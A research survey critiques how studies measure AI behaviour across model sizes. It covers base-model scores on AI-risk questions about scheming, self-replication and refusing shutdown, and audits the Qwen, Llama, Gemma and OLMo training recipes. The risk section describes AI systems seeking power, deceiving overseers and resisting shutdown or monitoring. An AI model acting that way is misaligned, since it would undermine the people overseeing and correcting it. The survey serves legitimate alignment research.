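Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one member of the Delphi suite, describes a suite inspired by Pythia that spans 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs of training compute. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin preregistered a forecast of its final loss, based on smaller runs, that was accurate to within 0.2%. *Meta Models* (2026) counts 88 runs on one recipe and notes three seeds each at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs. Those repeated runs are far larger than the ones van der Wal and colleagues were able to repeat. But both Delphi and DataDecide train larger models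 on more text, so a trend by size in either suite is a trend in both size and data.

### The matched-compute study of risk questions

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) came closest to a controlled propensity ladder in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained 255 base models and scored them on questions about AI risk.

Held and colleagues used matched-compute training, also called IsoFLOP, which fixes a compute budget C and trains models of several sizes, giving a model with N parameters C / 6N tokens. At 10^20 FLOPs, a model with half a billion parameters gets 33 billion tokens, one with a billion gets 17 billion, and one with two billion gets 8 billion. Loss plotted against size forms a U because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest lack data. The model at the bottom of the U is compute-optimal. They repeated this at seven budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs and fitted trends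 through the compute-optimal models.

This mostly removes Pythia's drift in tokens per parameter, because compute-optimal models keep a fairly steady ratio. However, the slope is now the change per tenfold increase in compute, which multiplies both parameters and tokens by roughly three. A hundredfold range of compute therefore covers only about a tenfold range of model size, and at 20 tokens per parameter the largest compute-optimal model has just under a billion parameters.

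Held and colleagues used one architecture and set depth, batch size and learning rate by formulas. The learning rate, for instance, is proportional to the square root of the batch size divided by the model's width. They trained 85 models on each of three corpora: CommonPile (openly licensed and public-domain text), DCLM Baseline (filtered web text) and Nemotron-CC (web text plus machine-written rephrasings). Marin hosts the models in one collection per corpus. The Nemotron collection has 88 entries, so anyone repeating the analysis will need to identify the 85 that were used.

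The questions come from 154 sets that Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model write. Held and colleagues sorted 28 of the behaviours into five clusters:

- **Self-improvement:** wanting more compute, more parameters or greater intelligence.
- **Influence:** wanting power, wealth, popularity or wide use.
- **Self-replication:** wanting to copy itself, build AIs with the same goals or find allies.
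- **Scheming:** accepting deception, or appearing helpful in order to pursue other ends.
- **Incorrigibility:** refusing shutdown, changes to its goals or human monitoring.

For each question, the researchers measure the probability the model gives to the answer that matches the risky behaviour, without having it generate any text. They average these probabilities over the cluster to get a risk likelihood. If each question has two possible answers and the model gives them equal probability, the risk likelihood is 50%.

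These are the slopes in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. For three of the clusters Held and colleagues give only the direction.

| Corpus | Self-improvement, influence, self-replication | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | Rising | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM Baseline | Rising | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC | Rising | +0.02 | −0.39 |

Held and colleagues also fit what they call a relative scaling law, which is the ratio of one trend to another:

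G(C) = γ · C^Δβ

Here γ is the initial gap and Δβ is the difference in the rates of change. With self-improvement as the baseline, influence and self-replication stay close to parity on every corpus, while scheming and incorrigibility become relatively less likely. On CommonPile and Nemotron-CC, the scheming score hardly moves, so its relative decline there comes from a rise in the self-improvement score.

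Held and colleagues conclude that larger-scale pretraining by default increases risks tied to capability and influence, and that adversarial risks would need some additional pressure to emerge.

### How much weight the slopes can bear

This design is much better than comparing released assistants from different developers, because every model size uses the same recipe and the three corpora serve as partial replications. Incorrigibility decreases on all three corpora, so the result is somewhat less likely to be an accident of one run.

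But the effects are tiny. Every trend stays between about 49% and 53%. The steepest incorrigibility slope is −0.39 points (about −0.016 logits) per tenfold increase in compute, a drop of 0.8 points over the whole study. If it continued unchanged to 10^26 FLOPs, a million times the largest budget, the drop would grow by another 2.3 points. These models' answers are close to evenly split on all five subjects, so the absence of scheming among them is weak evidence about models that lean clearly one way.

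There is also a reading of the slopes in which no propensity changes with scale at all. Let k be how well a model can tell which answer expresses the behaviour, from 0 to 1, and let ℓ be how far it would lean towards that answer if it understood the question perfectly. The score is then roughly

score = 0.5 + k·ℓ

A model that understands nothing scores 50% on everything. As comprehension k grows, the score moves away from 50% in the direction of the lean ℓ, even if ℓ is the same at every size. Many people in pretraining text want to be cleverer and more influential, and probably fewer approve of deceiving those they are supposed to help. A constant lean of this kind, combined with comprehension that grows with model size, would produce the published split.

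The differences between corpora fit this reading fairly well. On CommonPile, the rising clusters rise only mildly and incorrigibility barely falls. On the two web corpora, the clusters rise much faster and incorrigibility falls about ten times more steeply. Faster growth in k would produce both differences, but so would a difference in content, since web text presumably has more discussion of AI. The published scores cannot separate the two explanations. A control could separate them by giving the same models the same items but asking which answer a power-seeking character would choose. This would measure k directly, much as KnownLieBench checks whether a model knows the customer's entitlement before counting a lie.

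Drawing the clusters also involves some judgement. Wanting to acquire power counts as influence, but wanting to acquire it discreetly counts as scheming. Wanting to grow more intelligent against the wishes of one's creators counts as self-improvement, although it looks at least as much like incorrigibility. Since the main finding is a contrast between clusters, it would be useful to see the 28 individual slopes.

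A trend that looks flat in small models can also rise in larger ones. Canale shows this for the effort needed to hold a risk at a fixed level. If that effort is a sum of power laws with positive weights, the component with the largest exponent eventually dominates, and a fit to small models underestimates the growth. For example, if effort is 0.99 + 0.01·N, where N is model size in multiples of the smallest model, the local exponent (the slope on logarithmic axes) is 0.01 for the smallest model, 0.09 at ten times its size and 0.91 at a thousand times. A study covering only the first tenfold increase would show an almost flat trend. Canale's argument is about effort, not answer probabilities, which cannot grow without limit, but a rare tendency could follow the same pattern while it remains rare.

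Evidence from Held and colleagues counts in the study's favour on the question of data. They varied model size and the number of training tokens separately when they tested how well models predict regional varieties of English. Larger models trained on a fixed number of tokens showed nearly the same shifts between regions as compute-optimal models did. Adding tokens at a fixed model size left the gaps between regions unchanged.

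They did not repeat the test on the risk questions. Doing so would be worthwhile because, if size also drives those trends, results from Pythia and from matched-compute suites would be easier to compare.

### Why base models answer badly and hardly act at all

None of these models had any post-training, which limits what researchers can study with them. Held and colleagues name the effects of post-training as future work.

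Without SFT, chat-template markers carry little meaning for a base model, and its output has no fixed speaker. Given the prompt "Would you accept being shut down?", it may continue as a novel, a forum thread or a survey would, and "you" refers to whoever the text suggests. The probability of "yes" therefore reflects what text the model predicts will follow more than any settled disposition of the model's own.

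Scoring fixed answers avoids the rambling replies, but the format still matters. Held and colleagues tried three formats on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam:

| What the model sees and what the researcher scores | Variation in loss explained by compute | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown, letter scored | 28% | 82.0% |
| Options hidden, answer text scored | 68% | 57.7% |
| Options shown, letter and text scored | 61% | 81.3% |

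With the usual format, which scores only the answer letter, noise obscures most of the trend. Hiding the options creates a different problem, because the model may spread its probability over many wordings of the same answer. Researchers studying propensities in base models should use neutral questions like these to choose a format before they look at any risk scores.

Agentic behaviour is harder to measure because an agent has to complete many steps in a row. A model that manages each step 70% of the time finishes a twelve-step task in 1.4% of attempts. If one finished attempt in ten involved sabotage, a researcher would need about 720 attempts to expect a single case. Small base models usually manage well below 70%. Biderman and colleagues found that models under a billion parameters could not do simple arithmetic reliably even after 16 worked examples, and van der Wal and colleagues found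 chance-level scores on the harder multiple-choice tests at every size they trained. According to Marin, measures such as accuracy stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs, which is ten times the largest budget in the risk study. A sabotage rate of zero at these sizes therefore reflects a lack of capability, and by the definition used here, there is not yet a propensity to measure.

Marin works around this for capabilities by tracking the probability of the correct answer, which improves smoothly, and converting it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. The conversion works because better models converge on the same correct answers. Propensities have no correct answer to converge on, and a curve fitted to released assistants would also reflect every difference in their post-training.

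### What pretraining contributes

Researchers can still use base models to study the narrower question of how a given body of text affects a tendency at each size. Biderman and colleagues did this for gender stereotypes. They took deduplicated Pythia models of 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training from a checkpoint, using the same text in the same order except with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones.

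On WinoBias, which tests whether a model links occupations to the stereotyped pronoun, the stereotyped choice became less common at every size. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of more and less stereotyped sentences, bias also fell at every size and fell most in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The swap covered only 7% of training and barely changed general language performance.

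In the notation of the previous section, this estimates the effect of a change in training at four model sizes, so it also indicates whether the effect grows with size. It requires no chat format or agent. The usual caution about seeds applies, particularly to CrowS-Pairs, where Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the fluctuations came from the models or the test. But a researcher could use the same method with text about AI systems that deceive their developers or resist shutdown, and few other designs would isolate that text's contribution so well.

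Such results carry over only partly to assistants. If a tendency strengthens with size in a matched suite of base models, pretraining is enough to produce the trend. If the tendency stays flat, post-training may still create a trend. Post-training may also reverse an existing trend. The questionnaire study by Plisiecki and colleagues suggests this, because it found opposite slopes for base and post-trained models.

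Delphi now allows a stronger version of the risk study. Its largest model was trained with a thousand times the compute of the largest model in that study, and its upper budgets lie where accuracy begins to differ from chance. Its repeated seeds would also show whether a slope of a few tenths of a point exceeds the noise. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* covers midtraining runs at several of the suite's scales, but these track loss on mathematics and don't measure any propensity. Researchers have also fine-tuned Pythia models into simple assistants, but the released families that most people test are already post-trained.

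## Checking the instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma families

Most studies of behaviour and size use downloadable assistants, above all Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google DeepMind's Gemma. These models suit such studies because even the small ones can act, unlike small base models, and the large ones hold up well in ordinary conversation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores on a tool-calling test of 44.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 63.0% for the 32-billion model, both without writing out any reasoning. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers. In June 2026 the largest Gemma 4 model was rated 1451 and the leading closed model 1508, which means Gemma's answer would win about 42% of the time.

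These models are also widely used, so a finding about them is useful even if nobody can explain it. Developers have downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times, according to Google's figures in 4o4 AI's *gemma 4 byte for byte the most capable open models*. Researchers can test whether Qwen3-14B flatters users more than Qwen3-4B without an audit, because both are finished products, but they need the audit if they attribute the difference to size or extend the trend to models outside the family.

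An audit starts with a search of the technical report for passages that apply to only some of the models. These often contain words such as "flagship" or "lightweight", or a list of sizes. The next step is to check the download pages, because developers sometimes publish scores for models they never release. Anything that neither source settles should count as unknown, not as "the same".

### Qwen3 in detail

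Qwen3 has six dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. The flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion per token.

Pretraining is well matched across model sizes. Every model trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, made up of over 30 trillion of general text, about 5 trillion with more science and code, and hundreds of billions from long documents. The smallest dense model trained on about 60,000 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 1,100, so the ratio falls steeply with size, as it does in Pythia. Qwen set each model's learning rate and batch size using predictions fitted to smaller experiments.

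Post-training is where the family splits. The 32B dense model and the 235B flagship went through four stages:

1. **Cold start.** The model imitates long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and science. An earlier Qwen reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions, so even the flagships began by copying another model.
2. **Reasoning reinforcement learning.** The model attempts 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Over 170 steps, the flagship's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.
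3. **Thinking mode fusion.** More SFT teaches the model to answer either with or without written-out reasoning. The model from the previous stage generates the reasoning examples itself, so each flagship learned from different data.
4. **General reinforcement learning.** This covers more than 20 tasks. Some rewards come from fixed rules, some from a judge model that compares the reply with a reference answer, and some from a reward model trained on human preferences. The aims include making the model more helpful and engaging, so this stage could plausibly affect flattery.

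Qwen did not put the 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B models through any of this. It first trained them to imitate text that the teachers had generated in both modes. Then each model generated its own replies, and Qwen trained it to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or the flagship. Qwen does not specify which teacher each model had.

Qwen published two experiments that help to judge how much this matters. The first took one 8B checkpoint, which had already been trained to imitate the teachers' text, and continued its training in two ways. Reinforcement learning brought it to 67.6% on AIME 2024 in 17,920 GPU hours. Training it to match a teacher's probabilities brought it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, which is 0.33 logits higher. If the same gap applied at 32B, the confounding formula given earlier implies that the change of method would lower the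 fitted slope across the six dense models by about 0.14 logits per tenfold increase in size. This estimate is for mathematics, and Qwen made no such comparison for a propensity.

The second experiment tested the 32B model after each of its later training stages. One test, CounterFactQA, asks questions with false premises and checks whether the model notices instead of inventing an answer. With reasoning switched on, the model scored 50.4% after the second stage, 61.3% after the third and 68.1% after the fourth. Noticing false premises is close to a propensity, and the score rose by about 0.7 logits in stages that the five small models never went through. Any tendency they have to do this must come from their own pretraining or from a teacher model.

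Qwen did not release the 32B base model, although the technical report gives its benchmark scores. Researchers can therefore apply the same post-training to the five smaller base models, but they cannot do this for the largest dense model or measure how far Qwen's post-training changed its behaviour.

### What a trend across the distilled models measures

Dropping the 32B model leaves five that share a method and still cover a 23-fold range of sizes. But a trend across them may measure how well each one copies its teacher. Let t be the teacher's rate of some behaviour, s the rate that a student would show without distillation, and f(N) the share of the teacher's behaviour that a student with N parameters picks up. Then roughly

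student's rate = f(N)·t + (1 − f(N))·s

Suppose s is 20% at every size, so that size by itself has no effect, and f rises from 0.5 in the smallest student to 0.9 in the largest. If the teacher flatters 50% of the time, the students' rate rises with size from 35% to 47%, but if the teacher flatters 5% of the time, it falls from 12.5% to 6.5%. The students are the same in both cases, so the direction of the trend depends entirely on the teacher.

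Because both teachers are public, a researcher can check for this by giving them the same prompts as the students. If larger students agree with a teacher more often, prompt by prompt, and their remaining disagreements show no trend with size, copying is enough to explain the result. Another check is to compare the 32B model with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that has nearly as many parameters but was distilled. A large difference between the two would suggest that the training method matters. This check is rougher because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3 billion parameters per token, which could also produce a difference.

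### Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma 3

The older Qwen2.5 is in some ways the better family for this purpose. It has seven dense sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a 144-fold range, each with a released base model. Qwen describes a single post-training sequence of SFT, DPO and online reinforcement learning, but does not break it down by size. There is no known break like the one in Qwen3, but nobody outside Alibaba can confirm that the data and settings matched across sizes.

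Llama's version numbers make it easy to miss differences in how the models were trained. Llama 3.1 comes in 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three sizes went through the same training stages, but Meta used the 405B model to improve the two smaller ones during post-training. Researchers who want smaller sizes often add the 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.2. Meta made those by pruning (removing some parameters from) Llama 3.1 8B, then training the remaining network to match the probabilities of the 8B and 70B models. Llama 3.3 is a 70B assistant with new post-training on the Llama 3.1 base model. A "Llama 3" ladder of 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters can therefore combine models from three releases.

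Llama 4 is hardly a size ladder. Its two released models, Scout and Maverick, have 109 and 402 billion parameters, but both use 17 billion per token, so it's debatable whether they count as different sizes. Meta also trained Maverick to match Behemoth, a much larger model that it did not release with them.

Gemma 3 has five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google used distillation in both pretraining and post-training and added reinforcement learning at the end, as *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) summarises. The largest model was trained by the same method as the smaller ones, which is not the case in Qwen3. The amount of data differs, from 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model to 14 trillion for the 27B. Google has not named the teacher model, so nobody can run the prompt-by-prompt check.

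### The families of 2026

Documentation has become less detailed. Qwen released eight sizes of Qwen3.5 between 16 February and 2 March 2026, from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the official source cited on the 9B model's page is a blog post. Qwen's page for the 35B-A3B model describes reinforcement learning only as large-scale training across environments with millions of agents and increasingly complex tasks. It is unknown whether the small models were trained this way or learned from a teacher model. Base models are available at 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B and 35B-A3B but not at 27B, which annoyed users in *Base model, PLEASE!!!*, a thread that wping started on Hugging Face.

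The questionnaire study by Plisiecki and colleagues shows why these gaps matter. These are its scores for Qwen3.5, where a higher score means that a model more readily claims distress and similar states:

| Model | Base | Post-trained | How the researchers reached the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.18 | 0.52 | Chat template |
| 2B | 0.32 | 0.49 | Chat template |
| 4B | 0.30 | No score | Chat template |
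| 9B | 0.31 | 0.34 | API |
| 35B-A3B | 0.47 | 0.08 | API |

A straight line fitted to the base models rises by 0.15 per tenfold increase in size, while one fitted to the post-trained models falls by 0.27. These slopes are not enough to conclude that post-training works better on larger models, because the models differ in more than size. More than half of the fall comes in the last step, where the architecture changes from dense to mixture-of-experts. How the researchers accessed the models also changes between 2B and 9B, and an API may add settings or a system prompt that a local copy lacks. Qwen may also have distilled the small models and not the large ones, but its published material doesn't settle this.

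Later Qwen releases have fewer sizes. According to DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*, the open Qwen3.8 models are a 27-billion-parameter dense model that reads images and video, and a text-only mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Because the two also differ in architecture and input types, comparing them cannot establish a size trend.

Gemma 4's technical report leaves out much of what an audit needs. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) lists the four sizes available in April, and a fifth, with 12 billion parameters, was available by July. Google DeepMind provides both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. The technical report describes post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added reasoning mode, but doesn't name a teacher model or give token counts or a breakdown by size. It mentions training examples meant to reduce invented answers by encouraging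 hedging and refusal. Anyone comparing honesty across Gemma 4 sizes would want to know whether each size was trained on the same share of these examples.

The architecture varies a good deal between sizes. The two smallest models have a smaller image encoder than the 26B and 31B models. The 12B model has no separate encoder, and Google trained it from scratch with a new design. Pretraining included audio only for the three smallest models.

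Even the parameter count is ambiguous. The smallest model, E2B, has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters but about 5 billion in total, because it stores an extra embedding table for each layer. From E2B to the 31B model, size grows 13-fold by effective parameters but 6-fold by total parameters, so the same change in behaviour gives a slope about 40% steeper with the total count. The 26B-A4B model uses only 3.8 billion of its parameters per token, so it could go near either end of the size axis.

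Google tested the models without filters and reports minimal violations of its safety policies at every size, but gives no rates. If the rates are all close to zero, there may be little trend across sizes to find.

### The audit table

"Final only" means that the developer released no checkpoints from within a training stage.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Base model at each size | Same post-training at each size | Teacher | Public data | Public checkpoints |
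|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | Yes | One sequence described, no breakdown by size | None described | No | Final only |
| Qwen3, dense | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | All but 32B | No, four stages at 32B and distillation below | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B | No | Final only |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B, 122B-A10B, 397B-A17B | 0.8B to 9B and 35B-A3B, but not 27B | Unknown | Unknown | No | Final only |
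| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Yes | Same stages, but the 405B helped to train the others | 405B, for the 8B and 70B | No | Final only |
| Llama 3.2, text | 1B, 3B | Yes | Similar to each other, separate from Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, in pretraining | No | Final only |
| Llama 4 | 109B, 402B (17B per token in both) | Yes | Unknown | Behemoth, for the 402B | No | Final only |
| Gemma 3 | 0.27B, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Yes | One method described | Unnamed | No | Final only |
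| Gemma 4 | E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B-A4B, 31B | Yes | One method described, no breakdown by size | None named | No | Final only |

No family passes every check. For claims about the effect of size, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 have the fewest known inconsistencies between sizes. Qwen3 has the best-documented inconsistency, which a researcher can avoid by leaving out the 32B model.

### The Hot Mess of AI

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether more capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They give a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

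error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, added up over a set of questions. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are all inconsistent.

To study size, Hägele and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. Each model attempted 5,700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU 30 times each. The researchers sorted the questions into equal groups by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors were more consistent than those of small models on the easiest questions. They were less consistent on the hardest, though the researchers call that trend noisy. They expect the failures of advanced systems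 on difficult tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal.

The audit most clearly affects a side result from Hägele and colleagues. Accuracy rises more steeply with size among Qwen3 models that reason than among the base models or the assistants without reasoning, and they suggest that reinforcement learning and model size multiply each other's effects. But among the dense models, only the 32B had reinforcement learning. The others learned to reason from teacher models, so the steeper slope could equally mean that larger student models copy reasoning better. The models without reasoning were also scored differently, on their answer probabilities rather than on generated text.

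Distillation also directly affects the scatter that the main result measures. A student trained to match a teacher's probabilities learns both how accurate and how varied the teacher's attempts are. In Qwen's 8B experiment, distillation and reinforcement learning both raised average accuracy. Distillation also raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it at 90.0%. The two methods therefore appear to spread a model's attempts differently, and the largest model was trained with reinforcement learning while the rest were distilled. It's hard to tell which way this difference shifts the published curves.

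Using Qwen3-32B's reasoning length to sort the questions is a further problem. Hägele and colleagues found that when a model attempts the same question repeatedly, its longer attempts are more incoherent. Questions that make the 32B model reason at length may therefore be ones on which it is unusually incoherent, even if they are no harder than the rest for other models. Sorting by its reasoning length would then raise incoherence at the largest size in the "hard" group and lower it in the "easy" group, which is the pattern they report. Reasoning lengths correlate across the Qwen3 sizes, so the effect may be small. Sorting by a model from another family would reduce it further.

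Some of the pattern may also follow from how incoherence is calculated. If a model gets a two-option question wrong in a share w of its attempts, then in the squared-error version of the measure, which Hägele and colleagues also used, bias² is 2w² and variance is 2w(1 − w). Incoherence is therefore 1 − w, which is the model's accuracy. If a small model gets every hard question wrong 90% of the time and a large one 60%, incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.4 because the large model is right more often. On easy questions, incoherence can fall as models get larger. A small model that errs 20% of the time on each of ten questions has an incoherence of 0.8, while a large one that always gets nine right and always gets the tenth wrong has an incoherence of 0. With four options the relation between incoherence and accuracy is looser, but growing accuracy could still produce much of the contrast between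 easy and hard questions.

Gemma 3 shows the same rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 does not. On GPQA, a harder science exam, all three families tend to show it. Only Qwen3 changes method at 32B, so that change cannot fully explain the rise. However, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 sometimes gave answers that the software could not read, and the researchers treated these as assigning equal probability to every option. Small models probably gave such answers more often.

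Two of the study's findings don't depend on any released family being a clean size ladder. First, incoherence grows as a model reasons for longer. This holds within single models, and reasoning length predicts incoherence better than model size does. Second, bias fell faster than variance as size increased in a real size ladder of small models that Hägele and colleagues trained themselves. These models had 47,000 to 5 million parameters and learned to imitate an optimiser descending a simple mathematical function, a toy task very different from an assistant's work.

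### Social bias in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1

In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, Liu and Chu (2025) asked 12 models whether scenarios that express a social stereotype were biased. The misalignment rate is the share of these scenarios that a model calls unbiased. They averaged it over four datasets. For two of these, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, another model had rewritten the examples into realistic scenes where the bias is harder to spot.

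| Model | Misalignment rate, average | On BBQ, a question-answering set | On rewritten CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.24% | 4.98% | 3.28% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.57% | 0.12% | 20.26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.08% | 0.97% | 13.17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.86% | 5.18% | 20.53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.19% | 2.99% | 11.62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.04% | 31.25% | 36.58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.42% | 20.36% | 25.06% |

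Qwen2.5-14B is more misaligned on average than the three smaller models in its family, and Liu and Chu conclude that more parameters do not guarantee better alignment. That is correct for released models, but it doesn't imply that alignment gets worse with size or that something special happens at 14 billion parameters.

A straight line fitted to the log-odds of the five Qwen2.5 averages has a slope of 0.17 logits per tenfold increase in size (standard error 0.33), so there is no clear trend. The 14B model lies about 0.5 logits above the line. Qwen describes the same post-training sequence for all sizes, which doesn't explain the gap, but an undocumented difference in data or settings easily could. Chance could too, since there is only one model per size. The result also depends on the dataset. On StereoSet, the 3B model was slightly worse than the 14B, at 13.42% against 12.38%.

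A bigger problem is that every scenario in the count is biased, so a model that answers "biased" to everything gets a perfect score. The smallest model (1.5B) has a low rate, which may reflect good judgement or a habit of giving one answer. Testing it on similar but unbiased scenarios would show which. Without that test, the 1.5B model is a poor baseline for calling the 14B model misaligned.

Llama 3.1 shows the opposite trend, with less misalignment at 70B than at 8B, but the two models may differ in more than size. In the same study, Liu and Chu repeated the test with system prompts written to push the models into accepting bias. Under the prompts aimed at particular targets, the 8B model refused to answer 51.14% of the time and the 70B model 0.73%. This gap suggests that the safety training either differed between the two sizes or had very different effects on them. The published recipe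 is not detailed enough to tell which. Giving both Llama base models identical safety training and repeating the test would help distinguish the two explanations.

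## Using OLMo and Tülu, whose post-training is public

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has come close to running that experiment. In its Tülu 3 project, it applied a public post-training recipe to Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It also uses versions of that recipe for its own OLMo models, and for those it publishes the training data, the code and separate checkpoints after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR. A researcher can therefore fill in most of the record sheet from published documents.

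A post-training recipe can change with model size even when it is public. Ai2 tries to build the best model it can at each size, so it retunes settings and adopts improvements between releases. Researchers can see these changes because Ai2 publishes its recipes.

### OLMo 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters

Walsh and colleagues describe these two models in enough detail to compare them line by line.

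| | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | About 4 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Peak pretraining learning rate | 3 × 10^−4 | 9 × 10^−4 |
| Midtraining | Average of three runs of 50 billion tokens | Average of three runs of 100 billion and one of 300 billion |
| SFT prompts | 939,104 | 939,104, the same set |
| SFT learning rate | 2 × 10^−5 | 5 × 10^−6 |
| Preference prompts | 366,700 | 377,700 |
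| DPO learning rate | 1 × 10^−6 | 8 × 10^−7 |
| RLVR | One round | Three rounds |
| RLVR learning rate | 4 × 10^−7 | 3 × 10^−7 |

Only the SFT prompts match exactly between the 7B and 13B models, and Ai2 trained the 7B model on them at four times the 13B model's learning rate. Ai2 tuned each size separately, so comparing them means comparing two well-tuned models that were trained differently.

The midtraining difference matters because part of that data consists of instructions with answers. Each 7B run included about 8 billion tokens from FLAN, an instruction dataset, while each 13B run included about 17 or 34 billion, depending on the run. The 13B base model was therefore trained on more assistant-like text before SFT.

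The preference set for each model size combines that model's on-policy answers with answers from a pool of 20 models. GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. Ai2 used the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one and drew the rejected one from the rest.

The 13B model had more RLVR because, after one round, it did worse on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, than an earlier development version had. Ai2 therefore added a round on GSM8K problems and another on MATH problems. Since Ai2 based the amount of reinforcement learning on the model's scores, the difference isn't an effect of size under a fixed procedure. Comparing the two DPO checkpoints avoids this difference.

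Some details remain unclear even with a public recipe. For example, Walsh and colleagues give the strength of the 7B model's KL penalty as 0.05 in one place and 0.07 in another. This penalty limits how much RLVR changes the model.

### A size effect that depends on the training stage

Ai2 also reports a safety score after each stage, averaged over several safety tests. A higher score means a safer model. The scores for the 7B and 13B models changed between versions of the paper.

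| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original scores | 82.1 | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| 13B, original scores | 82.3 | 79.7 | 79.1 |
| 7B, corrected scores | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| 13B, corrected scores | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| 1B | 93.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| 32B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 |

In the original scores, the 13B model is 0.2 points safer than the 7B after SFT, but the final 13B model is 1.5 points less safe than the final 7B. Whether a study found that safety rises or falls with size would therefore depend on whether it used the SFT checkpoints or the final models.

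The change of sign disappeared when Ai2 corrected the 7B and 13B scores. With the corrected scores, the 13B model is behind at every stage, by 0.3, 3.4 and 3.6 points. *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), Ai2's announcement of the largest OLMo 2 model, attributes the change in scores to a bug in Ai2's evaluation software.

The apparent effect of size still depends heavily on the training stage. With corrected scores, the slope is −0.2 logits per tenfold increase in size after SFT and −1.7 in the final models. These slopes look steep partly because the two sizes are so close. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters is only 0.27 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so converting the gap in scores to a slope multiplies the gap, and any error in it, by 3.7.

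Noise could explain some of these gaps. If the score were a simple percentage of 3,000 independent prompts, the standard error of the gap between two models would be about 1.0 point at the original scores and 0.6 or 0.7 at the corrected ones. The original gap of 0.2 and the corrected gap of 0.3 would then be well within noise. The original gap of 1.5 would be weak evidence of a difference, while the corrected gap of 3.6 would be about five standard errors. The real standard errors will differ, because both models answer the same prompts and the score averages tests of different lengths.

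Variation between training runs could matter too. Ai2 tried up to four random seeds with its final settings but released one model per size. If results varied as much between seeds as in the earlier Pythia example, a gap of 3.6 points would not be unusual. The DPO learning-rate search adds to the uncertainty because the average score Ai2 plotted for it excluded safety.

Anyone reusing these models should also check which version they have. Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-13B-Instruct* (2024), the model's download page, still lists the original safety scores. It also explains that the first post-trained OLMo 2 models split text into tokens differently from their base models, so Ai2 trained replacements. Ai2 gave the replacements the old names in January 2025, and the old models now have the suffix "-preview". A study that gives only the model's name may have used either version.

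### Adding the 1B and 32B models

OLMo 2 has four sizes, but Ai2 changed the post-training recipe for the two newer ones, 1B and 32B. Both use a revised SFT set of 866,138 prompts. Ai2 removed examples that mentioned a training cutoff date and kept certain synthetic mathematics problems only if most of five attempted answers agreed.

The reinforcement learning algorithm also differed between model sizes. The 7B and 13B models used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces attempts that beat the prediction. The 1B and 32B models used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which needs no second network because it compares several attempts at the same prompt with one another.

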